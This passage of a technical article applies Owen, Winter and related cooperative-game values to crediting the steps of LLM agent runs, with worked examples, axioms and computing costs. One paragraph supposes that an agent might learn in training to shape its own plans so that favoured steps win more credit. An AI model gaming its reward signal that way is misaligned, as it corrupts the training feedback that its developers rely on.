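$$v = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq N} \lambda_T\, u_T, \qquad \lambda_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

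The axioms leave no choice about how to divide the credit in $u_T$. Steps outside $T$ change nothing, so they get zero. The unions that contain at least one member of $T$ are symmetric in the quotient game, because the worth stays at 0 until all of them have joined, and so they share the 1 equally. Inside each of these unions the members of $T$ are symmetric too, and they share equally again. If $m_T$ is the number of unions that $T$ touches and $B(i)$ is the union of step $i$, each member of $T$ gets

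$$Ow_i(u_T, \mathcal{B}) = \frac{1}{m_T \cdot |B(i) \cap T|}$$

If the game is multiplied by a number $\lambda_T$, the same argument shows that these credits are multiplied by $\lambda_T$ too. Additivity then determines the credits for $v$.

"All needed" is the unanimity game of all three calls. It touches two unions and has two members in "locate", so the search and the read get 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4 and the edit gets 1/(2 × 1) = 1/2. "Idle search" is the unanimity game of the read and the edit, which get 1/2 each. "Either suffices" takes three games:

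$$v = u_{\{\text{search, edit}\}} + u_{\{\text{read, edit}\}} - u_{\{\text{search, read, edit}\}}$$

Without the subtraction, a run with all three calls would count as two successes. The search gets 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 = 1/4, the read gets the same, and the edit gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2.

### The proof without additivity

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya object that additivity is a beautiful mathematical statement but expresses no idea of fairness. As Peyton Young did for the Shapley value, they replace additivity and the null-step property with marginality, which requires that a step's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions. They prove that the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies marginality, conservation and the two symmetry axioms.

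The proof is by induction on the number of unanimity games needed to build $v$. If that number is 0, $v$ is zero for every set. All unions are then symmetric and their totals add up to 0, so any rule that satisfies the four axioms gives each union 0. Symmetry within unions then gives each step 0, which agrees with the Owen value.

Suppose the rule agrees with the Owen value for all games built from at most $I$ unanimity games, and take a game that needs $I + 1$ of them. Let $T$ be the set of steps that appear in all $I + 1$ sets. A step outside $T$ is missing from at least one set. The step adds nothing in the terms that lack it, so deleting those terms leaves its marginal contributions unchanged and, by marginality, its credit too. The smaller game has at most $I$ terms, so the step's credit there is its Owen value, and the same must hold in the original game.

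We still have to determine the credits of the steps in $T$, if there are any. Every term needs all of these steps, so they are symmetric with one another, and the unions that contain them are symmetric in the quotient game. The credits outside these unions are already settled, so conservation determines the total left for the unions, and symmetry across unions splits it equally. We then subtract from each union's share the settled credits of its members outside $T$, and symmetry within unions splits the remainder equally among its members in $T$. The axioms therefore determine every credit, so the rule is the Owen value.

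In "either suffices", only the edit belongs to all three sets. To find the search's credit, we drop the joint term for the read and the edit, which does not include the search. The remaining terms give the search 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The read gets 1/4 by the same reasoning, and conservation leaves 1/2 for the edit.

If the developer adds a bonus for an edit that follows the style guide, and the bonus does not depend on any other step, then the search contributes what it did before, so by marginality it should get the same credit. The null-step property need not be assumed separately, because a null step has the same marginal contributions as a step in the game that is zero everywhere, where everyone gets 0. The theorem also holds when restricted to superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by combining. A developer whose reward is a sum of test results may still find additivity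 more natural, but both lists of axioms lead to the same rule, so accepting either is enough.

Other axiomatizations replace different parts of the list. *The Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values revisited* (Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2015) starts from rules that equal the Shapley value when every union has one member, and adds three requirements. The first is conservation. The second is that merging two steps of a union leaves the credits outside that union unchanged. The third is that for two steps in the same union, such as the search and the read, each one's credit changes by the same amount when the other leaves the union to stand alone. The second requirement solves the problem that the combined search-and-open tool caused for the Shapley value, because "repair" gets 1/2 whether "locate" consists of two calls or one.

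He and colleagues weaken symmetry across unions. In one of their three theorems, two unions must get equal totals only if no step in either union contributes anything when even one step of the other is missing. "All needed" meets this condition, but "either suffices" does not, because the edit can succeed with the read and without the search. To compensate, the theorem needs a stronger form of marginality, in which a step's credit may depend only on its contributions to sets made of whole outside unions and some of its own partners. Those contributions are the same for the edit in "all needed" and "either suffices", so it must get the same credit in both.

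### Redundant steps get the same credit as necessary ones

The search and the read get 1/4 each whether the agent needed both or either one would have sufficed. This is a serious weakness in a method for judging an agent's steps, because dropping the read would make the run fail in the first case but would only save a call in the second. A developer who has only the credits cannot tell which case applies, and a training algorithm that uses them as rewards will reinforce a superfluous read as strongly as an indispensable one.

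No rule can avoid this while satisfying conservation and both symmetry axioms. In both cases, "locate" and "repair" are symmetric in the quotient game, so each must get 1/2, and the search and the read are symmetric inside "locate", so each must get 1/4. The argument does not use additivity, marginality or the null-step property. The Shapley value, which ignores the grouping, gives the search and the read 1/3 each when both are necessary and 1/6 each when they are interchangeable. Even so, a credit of 1/6 is not enough to conclude that the read was redundant, since a small credit can have other causes.

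One remedy is to calculate another number alongside the credits. Casajus and Tido Takeng define the second-order marginal contribution of one player with respect to another, which measures how much the presence of $i$ changes what $j$ adds to a set $S$:

$$\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Let $i$ be the search, $j$ the read, and let $S$ contain only the edit. In "all needed", the read adds 1 if the search is present and 0 if it is absent, so the result is +1. In "either suffices", the read adds 0 if the search is present and 1 if it is absent, so the result is −1. A positive number means the steps depend on each other, and a negative number means one can replace the other.

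The same information appears if one removes the search from the game and calculates the Owen value again.

| | All needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of the read, with the search | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Credit of the read, without the search | 0 | 1/2 |
| Effect of the search on the read's credit | +1/4 | −1/4 |

Casajus and Tido Takeng prove that the Owen value is the only conserving rule for which the changes in credit when a step is removed reflect second-order contributions, both between steps and between unions (here, subgoals). They make this precise with three axioms modelled on marginality and the two symmetries. The Owen value therefore does respond to redundancy, but only through these changes. For two steps of the same subgoal, checking them takes little extra computation, because it uses only worths that the original calculation already required. An agent developer who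 computes Owen credits should therefore report this check as well.

### Should subgoals count equally whatever their size?

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call symmetry across unions one of the Owen value's most controversial properties. It requires equal credit only for subgoals that make the same marginal contributions in the quotient game. If every call in the bug fix made one test pass by itself, and the score were the number of tests passed, "locate" would get 2 and "repair" would get 1. A subgoal's size doesn't affect its credit when the larger subgoal contributes no more than the smaller one, as in "all needed", where the run fails without either.

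The main objection comes from bargaining. *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983) studies which groups would form, using the Owen value to measure what each player gets under a given grouping. This use rests on the idea that players join forces to strengthen their position. But joining can weaken it, a problem known as the Harsanyi paradox. In "all needed", the search and the read each get 1/3 if all three calls stand alone but only 1/4 once the two are grouped as "locate", while the edit's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

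Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, traces the loss to who may make offers. In a bargaining model that produces the Owen value, each union first agrees on a proposal, and then the other unions vote on one union's proposal. Every union has the same chance of being chosen to propose, so two players who join forces have one chance between them instead of two. Vidal-Puga changes the model so that a union's chance is proportional to its size, and each member keeps its "right to talk".

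Under the Owen value, joining forces can help or hurt players. Vidal-Puga discusses a three-player economy in which two players act as one against the third. If the pair can produce 2.5 on its own, joining raises each member's value from about 1.22 to 1.25. If the pair can produce only 2, joining lowers it from about 1.14 to 1.13. Whether a group gains or loses therefore depends on what its members can produce together, not on their number alone.

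Another argument for giving larger subgoals more credit does not depend on negotiation. When all three calls are necessary, the task fails without any one of them, and a rule that therefore credits them equally gives "locate" 2/3 for its two calls. Dividing credit equally between subgoals can give individual calls very unequal credit. If "locate" took nine necessary calls and "repair" took one, each of the nine would get 1/18 and the edit would get 1/2. A training algorithm that scaled its updates by these credits would reinforce the edit nine times as strongly as any of the calls that made it possible.

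The bargaining objection is weak for an agent, because a tool call has no position to strengthen and cannot refuse to join a subgoal. Vidal-Puga considers the Owen value a good measure when the grouping is imposed on the players from outside, as with the member states of a federation. Weighting subgoals by size would also reward idle steps. Hart and Kurz give the example of a person who says "I will have to check this with my wife/husband" and may get a better deal, because the other side now has two people to convince. In "idle search", the read corresponds to the negotiator and the search to the spouse. A size-weighted rule that Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study would give the read 2/3 and the edit 1/3, while the Owen value gives each 1/2, so the read would gain 1/6 from a search that did nothing. People can have reasons to accept that result in a negotiation, but in training it would encourage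 the agent to add useless steps.

Equal treatment is therefore the better default for agents, but it makes the credits depend heavily on where one subgoal ends and the next begins. If finding the file and reading it are treated as separate subgoals, "all needed" has three unions of one call each, and the edit's credit falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A subgoal's credit no longer depends on how many calls the others contain, but it does depend on how many subgoals there are. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn against directly comparing scores for groups under different partitions, because changing the partition changes the game. For agents, comparing credits across runs therefore requires using the same rule to draw subgoal boundaries in each run.

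The rule for grouping steps into subgoals should also be outside the agent's control. If the training software reads the subgoals from a plan that the agent writes, the agent may learn during training to write plans that put favoured steps in small subgoals. This would be harder if the boundaries depended on something the agent cannot easily relabel, such as which files a tool call read or changed.

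## Three or more levels: the Winter value and its cost

The Owen value handles one level of grouping, such as tool calls into subgoals, but an agent's run also has sentences and tokens below the tool calls. Owen suggested in 1977 that a union might contain smaller groups whose members are closer to each other than to the rest, as Besner (2018) recounts in *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values*. Winter (1989), in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*, extended the Owen value, and with it the Shapley value, to any number of levels.

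### Admissible joining orders

A level structure is a sequence of partitions $\mathcal{B}_0, \mathcal{B}_1, \dots, \mathcal{B}_{k+1}$ of the steps. In $\mathcal{B}_0$ every step is its own unit, in $\mathcal{B}_{k+1}$ all steps form a single unit, and each unit above $\mathcal{B}_0$ is made up of whole units from the partition below. Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and colleagues (2013), in *Share functions for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*, give the example of the European Parliament, whose members belong to national parties, which in turn belong to parliamentary groups, sometimes with subgroups in between. For an agent, the units could be sentences, tool calls, subgoals and the whole run. Two units are siblings if they belong to the same unit one level up, as the search and the read do in "locate".

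To add a layer to "all needed", suppose that the read consists of two sentences, one naming the file and the other giving the lines to display, and that the call is useless without both. The search and the edit take one sentence each. The Winter value of step $i$ is its average marginal contribution over the admissible orders:

$$W_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{\sigma \in \Omega} \bigl[v(P_i^\sigma \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\sigma)\bigr]$$

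Here $\Omega$ is the set of admissible orders, and $P_i^\sigma$ contains the steps that come before $i$ in the order $\sigma$. We start with all orders, discard those in which an outside step interrupts a subgoal, and then discard those in which an outside step interrupts a tool call. The four steps have 24 orders. Twelve of them keep "locate" together, and eight of those keep the two sentences of the read next to each other. Since all four steps are necessary, the last step in each order gets the whole credit. The edit is last in four of the eight orders, the search in two, and each sentence of the read in one. The credits are therefore 1/2 for the edit, 1/4 for the search and 1/8 for each sentence.

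Working down the tree gives the same numbers. *Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms, relevant coalition functions* (Besner, 2020) describes this procedure. The first two stages are Owen's two applications of the Shapley value, which give "locate" 1/2 and the read 1/4. The third stage applies the Shapley value inside the read, where the two sentences are worth 1/4 together and nothing separately, so each gets 1/8.

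For a unanimity game $u_T$, in which every step in $T$ is necessary, the procedure reduces to a product with one factor per level:

$$W_i(u_T, \mathcal{B}) = \prod_{r=0}^{k} \frac{1}{c_r(i,T)}$$

The number $c_r(i,T)$ counts the level-$r$ unit that contains $i$, plus those of its siblings that contain a member of $T$. For a sentence of the read, this count is two for subgoals, calls and sentences alike, so the formula gives 1/8. Additivity extends the formula to any worth function.

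### Symmetry between siblings and balanced contributions

Winter's own axioms are conservation, additivity, the null-step property and a new form of symmetry, as Besner (2020) reports in *Harsanyi support levels solutions*. The symmetry axiom concerns the game whose players are all the units of one level. If two siblings have the same marginal contributions in that game, they must get the same total credit. This axiom covers both of Owen's symmetry axioms, because a single step is also a unit, at the lowest level. It applies only to siblings, so the search and the edit can still get different credits. Level agreement holds at every level. The credits of the two sentences add up to the read's 1/4, and the credits of the read and the search add up to the 1/2 of "locate".

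Marginality can replace additivity and the null-step property for the Winter value, as it can for the Owen value. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya state this theorem and leave the proof to the reader. Their induction for the Owen value also works here, except that symmetry between siblings divides the remaining credit at each level, from the top down.

Calvo, Lasaga and Winter, in *The principle of balanced contributions and hierarchies of cooperation*, need only conservation and one other axiom, balanced contributions. For any two siblings $A$ and $B$, it requires

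$$W(A) - W(A \mid B \text{ removed}) = W(B) - W(B \mid A \text{ removed})$$

where $W(A)$ is the total credit of the steps in $A$. In words, the presence of the read must change the search's credit by the same amount as the presence of the search changes the read's. In "all needed", each would get 0 without the other and gets 1/4 with it, so both gain 1/4. The two credits themselves need not be equal. In "idle search", the search gets 0 with or without the read, and the read gets 1/2 with or without the search, so both changes are zero. The axiom says nothing about units with different parents. Removing one sentence of the read costs the edit its whole 1/2, whereas removing the edit costs that sentence only 1/8.

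These two axioms determine the credits uniquely. If we already know the credits for every run with fewer steps, balanced contributions gives the difference between any two subgoals' totals. Conservation gives the sum of all the subgoals' totals, and together these determine each one. The same reasoning divides each subgoal's total among its calls and each call's total among its sentences.

Calvo and his co-authors say their characterization has the advantage of applying to many important subclasses of games. It also suits trajectories, because both axioms refer only to one worth function and to versions of the run with whole units missing. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues describe a related 2011 result that combines level agreement with a condition familiar from the Owen value, that when either of two partners leaves to stand alone, the other's credit changes by the same amount. Here, if one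 sentence of the read becomes a subgoal of its own, the other sentence's credit rises from 1/8 to 1/6.

Balanced contributions is a reasonable requirement for partners who agree to cooperate, since neither could get the joint benefit alone. It is less obviously reasonable for sequential steps, where the search can influence the read but not the reverse.

### The recorded levels change the credits

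The table shows how the credits for the same run change when the log leaves out some of the levels, even though the worth of every set of steps stays the same.

| Levels in the log | Admissible orders | Search | Each sentence of the read | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 24 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sentences and tool calls | 12 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Sentences and subgoals | 12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
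| Sentences, tool calls and subgoals | 8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Dropping the tool calls from the full structure lowers the search's credit from 1/4 to 1/6 and raises the credit of each sentence in the read from 1/8 to 1/6. The read's total credit rises from 1/4 to 1/3 because the agent used two sentences for it. The Owen value solved this problem for subgoals, but it reappears one level down. If a developer merges logs from two agent frameworks and only one marks where tool calls begin and end, identical behaviour will receive different credits.

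An extra level has this effect only where it groups some siblings together and leaves others out. A level that puts all the steps into one unit changes nothing, and neither does a level that repeats the one below it, such as a tool-call level in a run where each call takes exactly one sentence. For most agents, the tool-call level is worth recording because a call has a clear boundary, with one request and one result, while the number of sentences around it is largely a matter of style.

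A tree also rules out some structures that occur in real runs. Suppose the search finds both the faulty line and a similar function that shows how to fix it. The search then serves both "locate" and "repair", but a level structure has to put it in one of them. In the original three-call version of "all needed", the search gets 1/4 in either place, but its placement changes the credit for the other two calls. The read gets 1/4 and the edit 1/2 if the search is in "locate", and these two shares swap if it is in "repair". Listing the search twice would not help, because some sets would then contain one copy without the other, which would mean that the same call both happened and did not happen.

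Overlapping units cause the same difficulty. A turn may finish one subgoal and start the next, and a grouping by subgoal may cut across a grouping by file. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues point to a different model, the coalition configuration, for unions that share members. To use the Winter value, the developer has to split the overlapping units into pieces that fit a tree or give up one of the groupings.

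### Counting the sets of steps

Grouping makes the calculation much shorter. Suppose a run of 100 sentences has 5 subgoals, each with 4 tool calls of 5 sentences. Without grouping, any subset of the other 99 sentences can come before a given sentence, so its credit depends on $2^{99}$ marginal contributions, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Grouping by subgoal alone reduces this to $2^{4+19} = 2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, because each of the other 4 subgoals is either complete or absent, and only the other 19 sentences in the same subgoal can appear in any combination. Grouping by tool call as well reduces it to $2^{4+3+4} = 2^{11} = 2{,}048$, because the 3 other calls in the same subgoal are also either complete or absent, and only the 4 other sentences in the same call can appear in any combination.

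In general, if units split into $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_L$ parts at successive levels, each step has $2^{(d_1-1)+\dots+(d_L-1)}$ marginal contributions. If every unit has $d$ parts, there are $n = d^L$ steps, and the count becomes

$$2^{(d-1)L} = 2^{(d-1)\log_d n} = n^{(d-1)/\log_2 d}$$

For a binary tree this is $n$ per step, and for $d = 4$ it is $n^{1.5}$. The count rises quickly with the number of parts per unit, reaching about $n^{2.7}$ at $d = 10$. Besner's paper on polynomial-time algorithms also covers uneven trees, showing that if every unit splits into at least two and at most $d$ parts, the time for all steps grows no faster than $n^d \log n$. He also shows that the plain Shapley value has no comparable shortcut for arbitrary worth functions. Changing the worth of one set changes the credit of every step in it, so an exact algorithm cannot skip any set.

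Neighbouring steps share many of the same sets, so an algorithm that stores each worth does less work than these counts suggest. Let $p$ be the number of ways in which a unit can be partly present, meaning neither complete nor absent. A single step has $p = 0$. For a unit with $d$ equal parts,

$$p = (2^d - 2) + d \cdot 2^{d-1} \cdot p_{\text{part}}$$

The first term counts the cases in which every part is complete or absent. The second counts the cases in which exactly one part is incomplete and each of the others is complete or absent. In the example, a tool call has 30 incomplete states, a subgoal 974 and the whole run 77,950. Exact credits for all 100 sentences therefore require the worths of 77,952 sets, including the empty set and the full run.

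### The price of rerunning an agent

A computer can add 77,952 numbers almost instantly, but measuring them can require rerunning the agent, as the intervention methods described in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) do. In some of these runs, the agent makes new choices. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), a kept step repeats its recorded action only while the state still matches the original run. Otherwise, the method draws a new action from the policy. The worth of a set is then an average over random outcomes, which a single run estimates only roughly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the causes of agents' failures, therefore runs the agent several times for each set of steps it holds fixed.

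If each set takes ten runs and each run uses 131,000 tokens, the average in the set-up Zhang describes, the 100-sentence example would require roughly the following.

| Credits for | Sets | Runs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 subgoals | 32 | 320 | 42 million |
| Also the 4 calls of one subgoal | 256 | 2,560 | 335 million |
| Also the 5 sentences of one call | 4,096 | 40,960 | 5.4 billion |
| All 100 sentences | 77,952 | 779,520 | 102 billion |

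Restarting from a saved state would reduce these figures only slightly. It avoids rerunning the steps before the first missing one, but most of the 77,952 sets lack some part of the first subgoal, so most runs would still start near the beginning. Ten runs also give a noisy estimate of a set's worth. If the agent succeeds half the time, the standard error is 0.16, which is larger than the 1/8 that a sentence of the read receives in the bug fix.

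Someone studying a run closely can therefore compute exact credits for its subgoals, and perhaps for the calls within one suspicious subgoal. Computing them for every sentence of every run in a training set is infeasible unless a predictor that takes little compute replaces the reruns.

### Splitting one unit at a time

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give a compact recursive formula. They use it to find which regions of an image led a classifier to its answer, but it works for any binary tree. Let $Q$ be the set of steps that have already joined. If a unit $T$ splits into $T_1$, which contains step $i$, and $T_2$, then

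$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

In one term the sibling $T_2$ joins before $T_1$, and in the other it joins after. If $T$ does not split any further, its members share $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)$ equally. The recursion starts from the empty set and the whole run, and it passes three siblings on the way down to a sentence of the read: "repair", the search and the other sentence. Each sibling can be present or absent, which gives eight marginal contributions with weight 1/8 each. Only the one with all three siblings present equals 1. For units with more than two parts, Rashid and colleagues replace the two weights of 1/2 with Shapley weights over all sets of siblings.

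SHAP, a Python library for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, uses the same recursion in its PartitionExplainer. Its documentation gives a quadratic running time for balanced trees, which matches the count of $n$ marginal contributions for each of $n$ steps. The documentation calls the results Owen values, although with more than two levels they are Winter values. This naming may be why *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, said the field had not yet paid attention to games with level structures. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) later used the Winter value by name, with added constraints on order, to value the data in a graph.

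When even a binary tree requires too many evaluations, the algorithm can stop at a fixed limit. It starts with the whole run as one unit and repeatedly splits the unit with the largest credit so far. Each split requires evaluating two new worths, $v(Q \cup T_1)$ and $v(Q \cup T_2)$. When the algorithm reaches the limit, it divides each unsplit unit's credit equally among its members. Rashid and colleagues used limits of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations for images with many thousands of pixels.

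Early stopping preserves conservation, because each split divides exactly the credit that the unit already had, but it does not preserve the null-step property. In "idle search", an algorithm that stops after separating "locate" from "repair" gives the search and the read 1/4 each, although the search did nothing. Choosing to split the unit with the largest total can also hide mistakes. If one call breaks a file and the next restores it, the subgoal containing both may have a total near zero, so the algorithm would leave it unsplit and give both calls almost no credit.

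The choice of tree strongly affects how well a limited budget works. Rashid and colleagues compared a tree that cuts the image into ever smaller rectangles with one that merges neighbouring regions of similar colour. The colour-based tree did better overall across seven experiments. Twenty people also ranked explanations from four methods by helpfulness, and put the colour-based tree first in 51% of cases and the rectangles first in 6%. By analogy, subgoal boundaries that follow the agent's work should need fewer splits than boundaries at every tenth turn, though images are weak evidence about agent runs.

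Binary trees save evaluations partly by treating siblings unequally. If a subgoal has three necessary calls, the Winter value gives each a third of the subgoal's credit. A binary tree has to pair two of them first, so those two get a quarter each and the third gets a half. A developer who adds levels only to save computation therefore also changes the credits. SHAP also offers a CoalitionExplainer, which allows more control over the hierarchy, according to SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*.

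### Sampling the joining orders

For units with many parts, the usual alternative is to sample orders. A program shuffles the subgoals, then the calls inside each subgoal, then the sentences inside each call. It adds the sentences in the resulting order, records each one's marginal contribution, and averages over many orders. The contributions in every order add up to the worth of the full run, so conservation and level agreement hold exactly in the sample, as long as the program uses the same measured worths throughout. But two symmetric steps get the same credit only on average.

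Saavedra-Nieves, García-Jurado and Fiestras-Janeiro (2018), in *Estimation of the Owen Value Based on Sampling*, show how to choose a sample size that keeps the error below a bound with a given probability. If every marginal contribution lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of orders $m$ for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$:

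$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, this is 738 orders for any one sentence. The number of orders does not depend on the length of the run, but the number of worths each order needs does. Each order of 100 sentences passes through 99 intermediate sets, so 738 orders need up to 73,062 worths, almost as many as the exact calculation. An error of 0.05 is also five times the average credit of 0.01. The error would usually be smaller than this bound. For example, if a sentence has a true credit of 0.01 and its contributions are all 0 or 1, the estimate of its credit would have a standard error of about 0.004 after 738 orders.

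Sampling therefore gains little on a narrow tree and much more on a wide one. A subgoal with 20 calls directly below it has over a million combinations of calls, and sampling avoids going through them all. *Causal Agent Replay*, which samples orders for the plain Shapley value, pairs each order with its reverse to reduce the error. The pairing also works for the Winter value, since reversing an admissible order keeps every unit together.

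When each worth has to be estimated from agent runs, the developer also has to decide how many runs to do for each set. For a fixed number of runs, running the agent once per set and sampling more orders is better than repeating the same sets. The average is unbiased either way, but sampling more orders reduces the error from both the choice of orders and the agent's randomness, while repeating sets reduces only the error from the agent's randomness.

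### A target or an approximation

Some people compute Owen and Winter values to obtain credits that respect the subgoals and tool calls, in which case the Winter value is itself the target. Others use them to approximate the Shapley value with less computation, as Cao and colleagues do for text. Rashid and colleagues also treat them as an approximation, calling their formula the "Owen approximation" and its results simply Shapley values, although they note that the two differ.

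More computation does not remove the difference between the Shapley value and the Winter value, because the difference is not a sampling error. The two values can also rank players differently. In a nine-player example of Besner's from the paper on algorithms, the Shapley value gives one player 6 and another 5.5, whereas the Winter value gives them 4.625 and 7.25.

SHAP's documentation notes that the two values agree for linear models, whose features do not interact. The product formula shows that they also agree when only pairs of steps interact. In any tree, two steps share all their larger units until some level separates them, so exactly one factor in the product is 1/2 and the rest are 1. Differences come only from interactions among three or more steps. Such interactions are common in agent runs, because an edit often depends on a read that depended on a search. The approximation is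 therefore least reliable where steps build on each other most. A developer who wants Shapley credits would do better to sample from all joining orders, which takes the same number of evaluations per order and converges to those credits.

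## Other hierarchical values and the axiom each gives up

The Owen value is the only rule that satisfies all five of Owen's axioms, so any other rule for crediting grouped steps breaks at least one. Most alternatives share a design that Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga describe. One rule decides how much each union gets, and another divides that amount among the union's members, based on what each subset of them could get in place of the whole union. The Owen value uses the Shapley value for both. The alternatives below change one or both rules, but all keep additivity and symmetry within unions.

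### Subgoals that keep only what they earn alone

Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that each union should divide only its own worth. Step $i$ of union $B_k$ gets its Shapley value in the game restricted to that union, so the union's credits add up to $v(B_k)$:

$$AD_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = \varphi_i(B_k, v), \qquad \sum_{i \in B_k} AD_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = v(B_k)$$

In the bug fix, neither "locate" nor "repair" achieves anything without the other. All three calls therefore get zero in "all needed", "either suffices" and "idle search", although the run is worth 1. Conservation holds within each subgoal but fails for the whole trajectory.

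In exchange, a step's credit depends only on its own union. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (Cho and Yi, 2011) uses this property to study video services whose customers lend storage and bandwidth to a provider. Each provider can share its savings with its own helpers, whatever its competitors do. For an agent, this property would let a developer credit the calls in "locate" without measuring any set that contains an edit.

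Whether this is a good exchange depends on the kind of group. *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure* (Casajus, 2006) distinguishes groups that produce their worth separately from groups that only bargain as a bloc over what everyone produces together. The Aumann-Drèze value suits the first kind, so it could work for an agent if each subgoal had its own test, such as whether the agent opened the faulty file. It leaves $v(N) - \sum_k v(B_k)$ undistributed, which is the amount the subgoals achieve only in combination. When the only test comes at the end of the run, that amount is usually the whole reward.

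### Equal weight for every set

The Shapley value gives every joining order the same weight. The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed for voting in 1965, gives every set of other players the same weight instead. The Banzhaf-Owen value does this at both levels. With $m$ unions and $b_k$ steps in union $B_k$,

$$BO_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}} \cdot \frac{1}{2^{b_k-1}} \sum_{Q \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \; \sum_{S \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \Bigl[ v\Bigl(\bigcup_{j \in Q} B_j \cup S \cup \{i\}\Bigr) - v\Bigl(\bigcup_{j \in Q} B_j \cup S\Bigr) \Bigr]$$

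A step's credit is its average effect when a fair coin decides whether each other subgoal, and each of the step's partners, is present.

This changes nothing in the original bug fix, because both kinds of weight are 1/2 when there are two players. The values differ once a level has three units. Suppose finding the file, reading it and editing it are three separate subgoals of one call each, all necessary. Each call can join four sets of the other calls but adds 1 only to the set containing both, so it gets 1/4 and the credits total 3/4. If the search and the read are interchangeable, they get 1/4 each and the edit gets 3/4, for a total of 5/4. In a longer run with ten necessary subgoals, each would get 1/512, for a total of about 0.02.

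Rescaling the credits so that they sum to the right total breaks additivity. Suppose one test requires all three subgoals and another requires only the first two. Rescaling the credits for each test separately and then adding them gives the third subgoal 1/3, but rescaling the credits for the combined score gives it 2/7.

The Banzhaf-Owen value also has a fault when unions differ in size. If "locate" has three necessary calls and "repair" has one, each call in "locate" gets 1/8, for a total of 3/8, while the call in "repair" gets 1/2. The two subgoals make the same marginal contributions in the quotient game, so symmetry across unions fails. Level agreement fails too, because "locate" would get 1/2 as a single step. Alonso-Meijide and Fiestras-Janeiro noticed the lack of symmetry and proposed the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value in 2002, according to *Quasi-Owen Value for Games on Augmenting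 Systems with a Coalition Structure*. This value uses the Banzhaf value between unions and the Shapley value inside them. Each call in "locate" then gets 1/6, and both subgoals get 1/2. Three necessary subgoals would still share only 3/4, because all coalitions of unions are weighted equally.

The repair has a small drawback. Merging two of the three calls in "locate" leaves their joint credit at 1/4 under the Banzhaf-Owen value but lowers it from 1/3 to 1/4 under the symmetric variant.

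### Splitting the surplus equally

Yoshio Kamijo objects to a different feature of the Owen value, which is that a member who contributes nothing gets nothing, however well the group does. Real groups often look after their weaker members. The two-step Shapley value, which Kamijo (2007), in *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*, introduces, therefore treats a union's own worth and its gains from working with other unions differently:

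$$K_i(v, \mathcal{B}) = \varphi_i(B_k, v) + \frac{\varphi_k(v^{\mathcal{B}}) - v(B_k)}{b_k}$$

The first term is the Aumann-Drèze credit. The second is an equal share of the union's surplus, which is what the union gets in the quotient game minus what it could earn alone.

In "idle search", "locate" is worth 0 alone and gets 1/2 in the quotient game. The surplus is 1/2, so the search and the read get 1/4 each, and the edit gets 1/2. The useless search gets as much credit as the read that found the faulty line. Kamijo uses this game to compare the two values. The Owen value gives the search 0, although the search and the read are indistinguishable within "locate" alone, where both are worth 0.

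Kamijo's value gains the axiom of internal equity, which requires equal credit for two steps that are symmetric within their own union, even if they work differently with steps outside it. To allow this, Kamijo weakens the null-step property so that a null step must get zero only if its union adds nothing to the other unions beyond the union's own worth.

*Solidarity in games with a coalition structure* (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2010) derives the same value from another axiom, which requires every member of a union to gain or lose the same amount when a player outside the union arrives or leaves. In "idle search", removing the edit lowers the credit of both the search and the read from 1/4 to 0. Under the Owen value, the read would lose 1/2 and the search would lose nothing.

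Calvo and Gutiérrez's example of how the Owen value violates this axiom can also be used to argue for the Owen value. Two partners hold 0.9 of a left glove and 0.9 of a right glove, and a third trader holds 0.1 of each. The partners get 0.45 each. When a fourth trader arrives with 0.1 of a left glove, the partnership still gets 0.9, but the left glove's owner now receives 0.425 and the right glove's owner 0.475. Calvo and Gutiérrez regard this shift as a lack of solidarity. But left gloves have become easier to replace, and a developer would want an agent's credits to shift in the same way when another step could do part of a call's work.

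The two-step value takes less computation than the Owen value because it never combines part of one union with another union. For 64 turns in eight subgoals of eight, it needs the worths of 2,288 sets, compared with 260,352 for the Owen value. But the sets it skips are the ones that show which turns helped later subgoals. If only a complete fix earns any reward, no part of a subgoal has any worth alone, so the first term is zero and all members of a subgoal get the same credit.

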